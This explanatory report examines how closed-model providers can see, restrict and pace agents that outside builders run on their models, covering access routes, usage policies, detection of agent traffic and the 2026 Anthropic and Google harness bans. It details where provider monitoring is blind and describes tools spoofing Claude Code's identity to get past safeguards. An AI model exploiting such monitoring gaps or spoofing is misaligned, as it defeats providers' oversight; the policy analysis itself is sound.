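# Levers that closed-model providers hold over third-party AI agents

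## What a provider controls when others build agents on its model

Most of the strongest AI language models are closed. The developer of a *closed model* does not release the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so everyone else must use the model through the developer's service or a licensed host. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access this way. A company that sells such access is a *provider*, and an outside company or person who makes a product on the provider's model is a *builder*. The builder's software sends requests to the model and receives its output through an *API* (application programming interface).

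Many builders now use these interfaces to make agents. An *agent* is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses actions, sees the results and continues with little human input. Some agents write software, and others answer customers, trade cryptocurrency or watch an inbox. The provider did not design these agents, but one that runs on a closed model cannot take its next step without sending another request to whoever hosts the model. This dependence gives the provider its *levers*, the means by which it can restrict what a builder does with the model. The provider might be able to use them to set the pace at which outsiders deploy new kinds of agents, or they might mainly protect its revenue, computing capacity and competitive position. The answer depends first on what the provider can observe and act on.

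### One step of an agent

For example, a developer might build an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. The developer writes a *harness*, the software that runs the model in a loop, executes its tool calls and manages its memory. A tool is any operation the harness can carry out, such as looking up an order or refunding a customer. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived.

The harness sends the model a request that contains the builder's instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of the tool's arguments). The provider receives all of this as readable text, along with the key that identifies the account. Its control is widest at this point, because it can refuse the request, slow it down, run a filter over it or charge more for it.

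The model then outputs a tool call, a short structured text with the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. The provider's training shapes whether the model makes the call or declines, but the call itself moves no money. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*.

Next the harness reads the call, and the builder's code executes it on the builder's machine. The provider has seen the tool's schema and will see whatever result comes back, but it never receives the code that executes the call. It therefore may not be able to tell whether that code pays out at once, waits for a manager's approval or writes to a test database.

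Finally, the harness sends a new request with the earlier conversation, the tool call and the result, and the model either answers the customer or calls another tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence for OpenAI's models, with the application again executing the call. An agent that makes twenty tool calls one after another sends the model a new request after each one, and the provider could decline any of those requests. The provider can therefore stop an agent halfway through a job, but it can't reverse a refund that has already been made.

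Tools that the provider runs itself are an exception. Anthropic executes web searches, page fetches and some code on its own servers, where it sees both the request and the operation and limits how many rounds the model can run before control returns to the builder. For a few other common tools, including a command line and a browser, Anthropic publishes the schema and trains its Claude models on it, which makes the calls more reliable, but the builder still executes them. The vast majority of tool use on Anthropic's API involves tools that builders both define and run.

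Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes limits on what a provider can reconstruct from its side of the exchange. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had to study them one at a time because it had no reliable way to link separate requests into one agent's session. It could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were security evaluations. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That figure could be too high, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, or too low, because some builders may review an agent's work later, out of Anthropic's sight.

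Anthropic could, however, follow whole sessions from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Claude Code used the same model, but Anthropic owned the harness.

### Routes to the same model

A builder can reach one closed model by several routes, and the provider's control changes with each.

The simplest arrangement is *metered access*, in which the builder uses the model through an API key and pays by the token (a fragment of text, often a short word). The provider has a contract with the builder, runs the model, receives the content and can switch off the key. Large builders often get more than the standard terms. OpenAI typically relies on custom contracts with large partners, according to its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Even with metered access, the provider may not know who is using the builder's product. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*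 recommends that builders attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, but OpenAI does not require it.

*Subscription access* comes through a flat monthly plan with usage limits, meant mainly for the provider's own apps. Agents strain such plans. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* terms for Claude Code bar outside developers from putting a Claude login in their own apps or routing requests through their users' plans, and allow Anthropic to enforce this without notice.

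In practice, the rule is less clear-cut. Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for subscribers who use outside harnesses, such as the open-source agent OpenClaw, and then paused the change on June 15, 2026. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* still lists third-party apps among the uses that count toward a subscriber's ordinary limits. So the provider knows the subscriber and sets the limits, but it may have no contract with whoever made the harness.

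Under *own-key access*, the user of a third-party tool supplies a personal API key, the tool sends requests with it, and the model's provider bills the user directly. JetBrains' *Bring Your Own Key (BYOK)* describes this arrangement for the coding agent Junie. The provider has a contract with each key holder, which the market research firm IDC thinks could make breaches easier to trace and punish (*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026). But the toolmaker is not part of that contract, so its tool can keep running on the model even after the provider cuts the toolmaker off. When OpenAI decided to stop supplying the coding tool Cursor, the first workaround in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* was for users to enter their own OpenAI keys.

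*Cloud resale*, in which a large cloud company sells access to a provider's model, takes very different forms. On Amazon Bedrock, the model is run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS does not share any traffic it stores and may suspend customers who break the applicable terms. The provider can still set conditions for access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are available on Bedrock only to customers who let AWS hold their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for possible human review, and AWS's *Data retention* attributes this condition to the model's provider. Anthropic also decides which customers qualify for an exemption. The June 2026 version of *Data retention* required customers to agree to share their data with the provider, but AWS has since replaced that requirement with its own review. The older Claude Opus 4.8 has no such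 condition, and AWS keeps none of its prompts or outputs for review.

In other cloud offerings, the provider keeps control of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a second offering on AWS, in which Anthropic operates the model and AWS handles only login, permissions and billing. Anthropic also runs the model and processes the data in Microsoft's Foundry, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards in Foundry can send flagged content to Anthropic's trust and safety staff even when the model runs on Microsoft's hardware. What Anthropic can see therefore depends greatly on which cloud offering a builder uses.

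A *gateway*, such as OpenRouter, is a service that passes requests to many providers' models through one interface. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a scrambled one. If the builder doesn't label its end users, they all share it. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns that one user's abuse can then get the builder's whole account blocked.

Gateways also make the routes interchangeable. OpenRouter's *BYOK* describes a builder with three keys of its own, for Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic. OpenRouter tries each key in turn, and if all three fail, it tries the same three hosts again through OpenRouter's shared accounts. A limit on one account may therefore just move the request to another. Some harnesses do a little of this themselves. On first setup, OpenClaw 2.0 looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and models already on the user's machine, according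 to *OpenAI cuts off Cursor*.

### Structured access

The hope that an interface can preserve control over a model's use predates today's agents. Its fullest early statement is *Structured Access* (2022) by Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford. Shevlane observed that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can therefore keep the file and let others use the tool within limits.

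Under this scheme, the developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, such as trained refusals, and others are procedures around it, such as vetting, monitoring, quotas and account blocking. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those limits by altering the model or making their own version. One way to make a version is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, which Shevlane suggested limiting with quotas on queries.

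Most of these controls don't apply to an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's consent and can train it to drop its safeguards. The developer also can't recall it, which Shevlane emphasized because nobody is good at forecasting a technology's effects before its release.

His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3. Outside developers needed OpenAI's approval for their applications, and OpenAI sorted uses into those that were generally safe, those that were forbidden, and those it judged case by case. It wanted to stop developers from building an open-ended chatbot, but would probably approve one that answered only mathematics questions. By monitoring the prompts, OpenAI could in theory notice if the mathematics chatbot began to cover other subjects.

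One objection is that these levers concentrate power in companies with a product to sell. Shevlane accepted this concern and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He added that open release lets each user use a model freely but gives them no say in how others use it. He was addressing who should hold the levers, and assumed that the levers work. They plausibly did for a mathematics chatbot, because everything the application did was text that passed through the API. It is less clear that they work for the refund agent, because its consequential actions happen on the builder's machine.

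### Pacing and its lookalikes

A provider can write usage rules, detect automated traffic, limit or charge for usage, and choose which models and features to offer. It can also end a particular account's or company's access (*revocation*) or withdraw a model from everyone.

A provider might use a lever for *pacing*, which means delaying the wide use of a new kind of agent until testing or safeguards catch up. Most restrictions slow somebody down, so delay alone doesn't show that a provider is pacing. The conditions under which the provider would lift the restriction are better evidence.

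If more money or chips would lift a restriction, it is a matter of pricing and capacity. Anthropic's plan for a separate agent credit appears to be of this kind, since Axios linked the company's limits to its shortage of computing power. A restriction for misuse depends on how one account behaves, and doesn't affect a well-behaved builder with an identical agent. If a change of owner would lift the restriction, the provider is excluding a rival or a customer it distrusts. IDC read the Cursor decision as partly competitive, while OpenAI said it doubted that Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, would keep to its terms. Pacing applies to every builder of a given kind of agent, regardless of who they are or how much they pay, until the tests are done or the safeguards are in place.

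Decisions can mix these motives. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 involved safety, capacity and government oversight. A company's stated reasons are evidence of its purpose, but a company that benefits commercially from a restriction has an incentive to call it a safety measure.

### The argument in four premises

The case that closed-model providers can pace outsiders' agents rests on four premises:

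1. The provider can tell which deployments are agents and what they do.
2. It can slow or stop some of them without stopping the rest.
3. It has safety reasons to do so, and it acts on them.
4. A restricted builder cannot soon get the same from another model.

The argument needs all four premises, though each would weaken it differently if it failed. A provider that cannot recognise a new kind of agent has to rely on what builders tell it or restrict everybody. If it can recognise the agent but has only levers that can't target it precisely, each delay also affects customers who pose no such risk, and the provider has to be willing to accept that. If the third premise fails, the provider has the power to delay agents but doesn't use it, or uses it for other purposes. The fourth premise determines how long any delay can last, because a restriction by one provider holds a builder back only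 until the builder moves the agent to another closed model or to an open-weight one.

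## Usage policies and what they say about agents

A builder who signs up for a closed model accepts several documents, the broadest of which is the usage policy, a public list of forbidden and restricted uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on November 12, 2026, binds everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including customers of cloud hosts and end users of other companies' products. A contract makes the policy enforceable. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API, also require builders to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the model.

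Product terms add conditions for particular models and features, and they override the general contract where the two conflict. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate some models as "Covered Models" and review what customers send to them, even if it had earlier agreed to keep none of their data. Custom contracts often loosen the rules. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for government customers, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, allow case-by-case exceptions for particular partners.

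A provider can apply such rules by approving each application before launch, or by letting everyone launch and acting against the violations it finds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now rely mostly on enforcement after launch, but OpenAI started with approval.

### How OpenAI reviewed GPT-3 applications

The approval that Shevlane described was a "production review" before launch, which OpenAI introduced when it opened its API in June 2020. OpenAI asked who the end users were, how risky the application was and how the builder planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI worried most about programs that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Builders could improve their chances of approval by keeping a human in the loop, limiting the topics or capping the length of outputs.

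OpenAI's pre-launch review covered nearly all GPT-3 applications. According to Packt's *Going live*, an application counted as live once more than five people, including colleagues, received its outputs, and a builder who launched without approval could lose their API key without warning. On OpenAI's developer forum, the user s1 described a program that matched musicians' names against a database and never showed anyone GPT-3's output. The reply was that this program also needed a review, which usually took one or two business days. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3 by March 2021.

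Some kinds of application could not pass OpenAI's review at all. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. The best-known closure, later that year, was of Project December, a site where visitors could design their own chatbots. Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, had built the site and a chatbot called Samantha. One man used the site to imitate his dead fiancée. OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project to prevent possible misuse or shut it down, Futurism reported, and on September 1, 2021 Rohrer posted an email from OpenAI that he called Samantha's "death sentence" (NDTV). He had opened the site to the public in the summer of 2020 with a borrowed test credential, so it ran for about a year without going through the review meant to catch such applications.

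Even so, the production review is closer to pacing than anything in today's policies. It applied to every builder, no one could pay to avoid it, and OpenAI intended to permit more uses as it learned. Long texts are the clearest example. OpenAI feared that propagandists would use GPT-3 to write misleading articles, so it capped output length and ran a pilot with a few customers. The caps had little effect on violations, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). By then, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not anticipated or had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products. Approval in advance is weak against such misuse because reviewers look for the misuse they already have in mind.

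OpenAI dismantled its application review system in steps. In November 2021 it dropped the waitlist for GPT-3, crediting progress with its safeguards, but kept the application review. In October 2022 developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer. On November 9, 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring registration and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. It said it had ended the waitlist because it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, and it also wanted to spare developers "excessive friction". Three weeks after the last step it released ChatGPT, its own open-ended chatbot.

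Providers still require advance approval in a few cases. OpenAI must approve gateways and other services that give third parties direct access to its models, as well as uses in national security and law enforcement. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), applications with looser safety settings may need Google's approval. Anthropic runs verification programs for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences who want adjusted safeguards. These approvals depend on the customer, the field or the safety settings, and none of the three companies requires approval on the grounds that an agent will act with little supervision.

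### What the current rules require

All three companies hold the user responsible for what an agent does. Anthropic's policy has one short item on agents. It applies the same rules to agents as to any other use and holds users responsible for actions taken "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". Google makes builders solely responsible for the tasks its agentic services perform, including its Computer Use API, which lets a model operate a computer. The builder decides whether the service suits the job, what data and systems it can reach, and how closely to supervise it. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI asks users of its own agentic features to provide oversight that suits the task and its potential consequences.

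The more demanding rules require human review in particular fields. Anthropic lists 11, among them medicine, credit, housing and employment. In these fields, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it, and the person affected must learn that AI was involved. OpenAI bans the automation of "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI's *Usage policies* from 2025 had "decisions" instead of "actions", and the new text also mentions transactions and submissions, a sensible change now that models do more than advise. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a narrower ban, which covers automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm individual rights in high-risk fields.

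Anthropic makes an exception that lets an agent pay an insurance claim without human review where the law permits, but a person must review a claim before the agent denies it. The two cases differ only in the possible harm to the claimant, since the agent is equally autonomous in both.

Two rules do come close to regulating autonomy. Anthropic has special requirements for hardware that acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and could hurt someone, such as a vehicle or an industrial press. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if the connection to Anthropic fails, and a controller that doesn't depend on the model must enforce limits on factors such as speed and force. Under Google's rule, builders who use its agentic services may not "automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation".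 This preserves a human check while the agent is working, but only where the service asks for confirmation.

Anthropic has the strictest disclosure rule. Any consumer-facing agent that communicates directly with outsiders must tell them it is an AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. The refund agent from the previous section would need such a notice, but refunds are not among Anthropic's high-risk fields, so no person would have to review them. OpenAI's usage policies ban deceit and impersonation but impose no general duty to disclose. Google forbids passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive.

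Anthropic can also now restrict users if it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version of its policy let it do so if it learned of one, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. This matters for agents because a provider that sees only the model's side of the exchange can often only suspect a violation.

### Three agents under these rules

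An agent that picks and buys shares with its owner's money, without human review, seems to break Anthropic's usage policy. The policy's high-risk fields include personalized recommendations to buy or sell specific investments, including digital assets, and a qualified person must review such a recommendation before it is carried out. An owner with enough training or experience could do the review, but then the agent would no longer be trading alone. Anthropic's exclusions probably cover an agent that only makes trades its owner has already decided on or applies a fixed formula. The policy is less clear about an owner who knowingly lets the agent gamble, since Anthropic wrote these requirements to protect individuals from other people's use of AI.

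OpenAI bans unreviewed financial transactions that materially affect someone's consequential interests. This would plausibly cover an agent managing a family's savings but not one trading $50. OpenAI was stricter with its own product. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to automate stock trading at all, but this guidance never applied to agents that builders made with the API. Google's ban probably doesn't cover a trading agent, because losing one's own money is hard to describe as a harm to one's rights.

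An agent that posts under a human name is subject to more rules. If the name is invented and readers are meant to believe the person is real, Anthropic's ban on fake personas, OpenAI's ban on deceit and Google's ban on false claims of human authorship all apply. If the agent posts under its owner's real name with the owner's consent, it is less clear whether it breaks the rules. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives impersonation without consent as an example of what agents must not do. But Anthropic also forbids convincing people that they are talking to a human when they aren't, so the agent would probably break that rule once it began to answer replies. Google's rules depend on whether there is an intent to deceive.

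These rules don't limit how independently the agent posts. Anthropic used to treat automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use that required human review and disclosure. Rijo found that the November policy dropped this category and added prohibitions on fake reviews, fake accounts and networks of sham websites.

The last case is a *harness that gives a model persistent memory and shell access*, so the model can keep notes between sessions and run commands on a computer. OpenClaw does roughly this, and of the three cases it is the most like a new kind of agent. None of the three companies' rules forbid it or require anyone to review it. Anthropic prohibits malware and hidden remote-access tools, but only where the system's owner hasn't authorized them, and here the owner installed the harness on purpose. Google's confirmation rule would apply if the harness used Google's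 agentic services. Otherwise the builder is responsible for whatever happens.

The harness can still break a rule through how it connects to the model. Besides the ban on routing requests through subscriptions, Anthropic bars services that misrepresent which product is sending the requests, and Google has banned accounts that connected OpenClaw to its Antigravity coding tool. The same harness would be allowed if it used an API key.

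The policies regulate kinds of harm and treat autonomy mostly as an aggravating factor, when an unsupervised agent works in a field where mistakes have serious consequences. None of the three companies limits how long an agent may run, how many steps it may take, what it may remember or whether it may start other agents. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier study of 30 developers' policies, counted 127 distinct restrictions and found that developers differed widely in which ones they imposed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documented 30 prominent agents, found that most of their developers share little information about safety and evaluations, so a provider that wanted to add rules about autonomy would get little help from what they publish.

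A rule about harm singles out dangerous uses more often than a rule about autonomy would, because a long-running agent that sorts photographs is harmless, while a single unsupervised step can ruin someone's credit. But rules about harm are poorly suited to pacing. Under the GPT-3 review, a new kind of application had to wait until OpenAI had looked at it. Under the present policies it launches immediately, and the provider has to notice it, decide that it is dangerous and write a rule. Introducing a rule can be quick, since Anthropic published its latest policy five weeks before it took effect and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its own, but noticing the application may take much longer.

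### Competing products and training on outputs

Other clauses protect the provider's business more directly. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using its services "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models, and its usage policy forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission. Google forbids using its API to develop models that compete with its services. OpenAI has a similar clause in its services agreement, with some exceptions. Its older *Business Terms* gave an idea of the scope of these exceptions by allowing a builder, for instance, to train a classifier for its own use but not to sell it.

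OpenAI's November 2026 policy spells out the ban in much more detail. Builders may not use OpenAI's models to write training tasks, score answers or filter training data for a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's. The ban also covers outputs that a builder collected for another purpose, such as a product or an evaluation, and later used for training. OpenAI justifies the ban by saying that training on outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This is a reasonable concern, but the ban would still apply to a rival that trained on OpenAI's outputs and added excellent safeguards.

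The effect of non-compete terms on agent builders depends on the wording. OpenAI and Google restrict competing *models*, and an agent harness is not a model. Anthropic's phrase "competing product or service" is broader, and Anthropic sells its own coding agent. The same contract allows builders to power their own products with Claude, so a company that builds a coding agent on Claude can't easily tell from the text whether its product is allowed.

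These clauses also make it harder for a builder to become independent. A company whose agent has completed thousands of jobs on a closed model has a record of every step, which would be excellent for training a cheaper model to do the same work. OpenAI's policy mentions the selection of "trajectories", the usual term for such records. The builder can still take its harness to another provider, but it breaks the contract if it trains a substitute on what the first provider's model did.

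### Safety research and safe harbours

Broad terms can also deter the people who test these systems. Researchers often look for dangerous behaviour by trying to get past a model's safeguards, as attackers do. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, although it permits research and model evaluation within its rules. Anthropic allows authorized security research on other systems, but researchers need its permission before jailbreaking Claude itself (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). Google prohibits circumventing safety filters but says it may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes.

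This matters for pacing. If a provider holds back a kind of agent until it has been tested, and outsiders need the provider's consent to run the tests, the provider controls both the delay and much of the evidence for ending it.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that researchers who fear a lawsuit or a lost account may avoid useful work or keep quiet about what they find. They asked developers to commit to not suing over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and not suspending researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). They considered companies' own research access programs a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses who gets in.

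Attackers can be hard to tell from researchers because they can claim to be researchers and their prompts may look identical. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. OpenAI lets any user appeal its enforcement decisions, but an appeal comes after the suspension, when a researcher in the middle of a study may already have lost the access the study needed.

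## Detecting agent traffic and identifying builders

Providers now enforce most of their rules after an agent launches, so they first have to find the forbidden agents among everything else that runs on their models. They have plenty of evidence, but much of it doesn't show whether an agent is forbidden.

Four questions are easy to confuse: whether software is sending the requests, which harness it is, who built it, and whether the agent is dangerous. A provider may know the answer to one and know little about the others.

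### What the evidence can answer

Automation is usually the easiest thing to notice. An agent sends its next request as soon as a tool returns a result, and it may continue all night. This timing and volume stand out on a subscription, where the provider expects a person at a keyboard, but they mean little with metered access, where software sends nearly every request. A list of tools in the request is better evidence that the model is working as an agent. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic defined an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it act. This definition is practical, but it covers both the refund agent and a chatbot that can look up the weather.

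Several signals help a provider recognise the harness. Client software normally gives its name with each request. The type of credential also helps, because subscribers sign in through OAuth, which gives an app a token instead of the user's password, while builders are supposed to use API keys. Many harnesses send the same system prompt (the standing instructions for the model) and the same tool names every time. A provider's own app may also report telemetry (data about how the app is running) that an outside harness doesn't send. Most of these signals originate in the builder's software, so they work best on builders who don't try to disguise their traffic.

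To identify the builder, the provider can start with the account name, the payment method and the requests' IP addresses, then look for other accounts that share them. But under own-key access, the account holder is the user, not the builder.

Whether an agent is dangerous depends mostly on its task and on what its tools can reach. Providers look for danger with classifiers, models that sort prompts and outputs into categories such as fraud or malware. Identifying the harness is a poor substitute for classifying what the agent is doing. One person may use OpenClaw to file receipts while another uses it to harass an ex-partner. Blocking OpenClaw stops both of them, but not a third person who harasses someone with the provider's own app.

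### Classifying a million tool calls

Anthropic's autonomy study gives some idea of how much a provider can learn from content. Claude read each tool call in the sample together with the system prompt and the conversation so far, then scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong, and a 10 meant possible substantial harm. Low autonomy scores meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

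High autonomy often came with low risk. Routine computer system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and 2.2. Retrieving patients' medical records was riskier, at 4.4, but scored only 3.2 for autonomy. A detector that flagged agents for high autonomy would therefore catch many low-risk ones and miss some that handle sensitive data.

Most of the traffic looked fairly low-risk. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

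Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. The company used the scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements. It also left out any group of actions that too few customers performed. This privacy rule is sensible, but it would have hidden a new kind of agent while only a handful of builders were trying it. Anthropic could presumably look more closely in an abuse investigation, though it would need some reason to start one.

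### What stays out of sight

A provider can't see what the builder's code does with a tool call, and it may also lose track of the overall job. Harnesses often summarise old steps to save space, and some divide a job among several agents with separate conversations. An agent that reads staff lists in one conversation and writes emails in another may look harmless in both.

Builders are harder to identify when they use gateways or cloud hosts, because the provider may see one large customer instead of thousands of builders. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, warned that some third-party aggregators automatically obscure data about their users. This also makes traffic harder to trace when the builder has no wish to conceal anything.

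Under zero data retention, which Anthropic offers to some organisations that use Claude Code, the provider processes a customer's content without storing it. The provider can still run automatic checks as requests pass through, but it can't search earlier conversations for a kind of agent it has just learned about. This is a serious gap for pacing, because a provider can't write a classifier for a kind of agent that nobody has anticipated. Anthropic has the right to review traffic on its "Covered Models" despite zero-retention agreements, which closes the gap for those models only.

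### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1% of them (10,000) run agents that its rules forbid. Its detector flags 95% of the forbidden agents (its sensitivity) and 2% of the accounts that have done nothing wrong (its false-positive rate).

The detector correctly flags 9,500 accounts and misses 500. It also flags 2% of the other 990,000 accounts, which is 19,800. Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flags are right, or about 32%. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that break the rule, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then

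share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching every forbidden agent would barely raise the share of correct flags, to about 34%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 91%.

The share of flags that are correct depends just as much on how common the forbidden agent is. If only 0.1% of accounts ran it, the original detector would flag 950 of them and 19,980 innocent accounts, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. A new kind of agent is rare when it first appears, which is also when a provider would most want to slow it down.

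The provider could run a second check on the flagged accounts. If the second check were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 96% of the accounts that failed both would be real violators. But the mistakes are likely to be related. If the first check flags a busy shop's refund agent because it runs all night, a second automated check probably will too. Human reviewers can look at different evidence, but reviewing 29,300 flags at ten minutes each would take about 4,900 hours.

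How much these errors matter depends on what the provider does after a flag. Asking a flagged customer for an explanation causes some irritation, but closing every flagged account loses the provider two legitimate customers for each violator it removes. A smaller share of flags are wrong when the provider is looking for something common and distinctive, such as a popular harness that connects in a forbidden way. Anthropic and Google both tried this in early 2026, and both ended up reversing bans.

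### Anthropic's block on outside harnesses

On January 9, 2026, Claude subscribers found that several outside tools had stopped connecting. They included OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and Clawdbot, which later became OpenClaw (PiunikaWeb, 2026). According to VentureBeat, OpenCode had been running on subscribers' Claude plans by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". He gave mainly technical reasons. Outside tools produced unusual traffic without the telemetry that Claude Code sends, which made it harder for Anthropic to debug problems, manage rate limits and help customers. Users also tended to blame the model when an outside harness failed.

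Many developers suspected that the real reason was money. One Hacker News user, dfabulich, estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use tokens worth more than $1,000 at API prices, while Anthropic's Max plan cost $200. The web developer Mark Jaquith asked why Anthropic would care, since subscribers had the same usage limits in any client. Other developers replied that Claude Code slowed the rate at which people used tokens, while an outside agent could run at full speed overnight. Both explanations may be true, but neither concerns whether the agents were dangerous.

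Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically closed some accounts it had not meant to ban, which VentureBeat described as collateral damage from the rollout. By January 10, Shihipar said Anthropic had lifted all the known bans the issue had caused, but the block itself stayed in place. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". The developer Artem K thought it was about as gentle as it could have been, because most users got a polite message and kept their accounts.

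Anthropic had identified a harness and a type of credential but had made no finding about what the agents were doing. It pointed toolmakers to the API. The block was fast and broad, but users were circulating patches within hours, and OpenCode soon added support for OpenAI's plans. Axios reported that Anthropic later moved to allow outside harnesses under separate billing.

### Google's Antigravity bans

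Google's crackdown came six weeks later and was harsher. Users had connected OpenClaw to their Antigravity logins to run the agent on Google's Gemini models. Over the weekend before February 23, 2026, many lost access, including some who paid $250 a month for Google's Ultra plan. According to VentureBeat, Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, blamed a "massive increase in malicious usage" that had degraded the service for other customers.

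"Malicious" is an odd word here, since Mohan also acknowledged that some of the users had not known they were breaking the rules. Google's complaint was about capacity. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Google went after accounts where most of the activity came from outside the Antigravity product, and that in many cases outside tools accounted for more than 90% of an account's traffic. A share that high is strong evidence of which harness an account was using. Few people would reach it by accident, so Google probably identified most of these users correctly, though it gave them no warning.

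VentureBeat also saw a competitive side to the decision. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI a week earlier. He called the bans "draconian" and said that even Anthropic got in touch when it had a problem, according to Business Today (2026).

It was unclear how much access the users had lost. Google said it had cut off only Antigravity, but some users reported being locked out of their Google accounts entirely, and others reported losing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. One user posted an email saying that Google had disabled the whole account over a policy violation, but the email did not mention OpenClaw.

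On February 27 Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. A post in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, described a system-wide automated unban. Google kept the rule, though, and updated its FAQ to name Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as prohibited with an Antigravity login. It directed people who wanted to use such tools to its API keys.

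Some users still couldn't work out what they had done. In a forum post titled *Appeal*, a subscriber described two suspensions. After the first, the subscriber assumed that OpenClaw was to blame, admitted to using it and got access back in three days. After the second, the subscriber suspected an extension that automatically sent messages to trigger early quota resets. This is one person's guess, but it shows that appeals work badly when the provider doesn't say which behaviour led to the suspension, because the user can admit to the wrong one and continue the one that caused it.

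On November 28, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of a disabled Google account. Google's message said that the account appeared to belong to a group used to violate its policies, possibly by a bot. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) attributes the lock to Google's automated fraud checks, which were set off when Noah activated a gifted trial on the account after leaving it unused for some time. Many developers wrongly assumed that Antigravity was the cause and worried about losing their email. Google restored the account the next day and called the lock a false positive. Some of the whole-account losses that users reported in February could have had similar causes, but Google has not settled the question.

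On December 1, 2026, Google rewrote the Antigravity terms. The old terms allowed it to suspend or terminate a violator's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts". Under the new terms, violators can lose access to Antigravity and can appeal, but the rest of their Google account is unaffected, according to *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026). False positives therefore do much less harm to customers, which makes it easier for Google to act on imperfect evidence.

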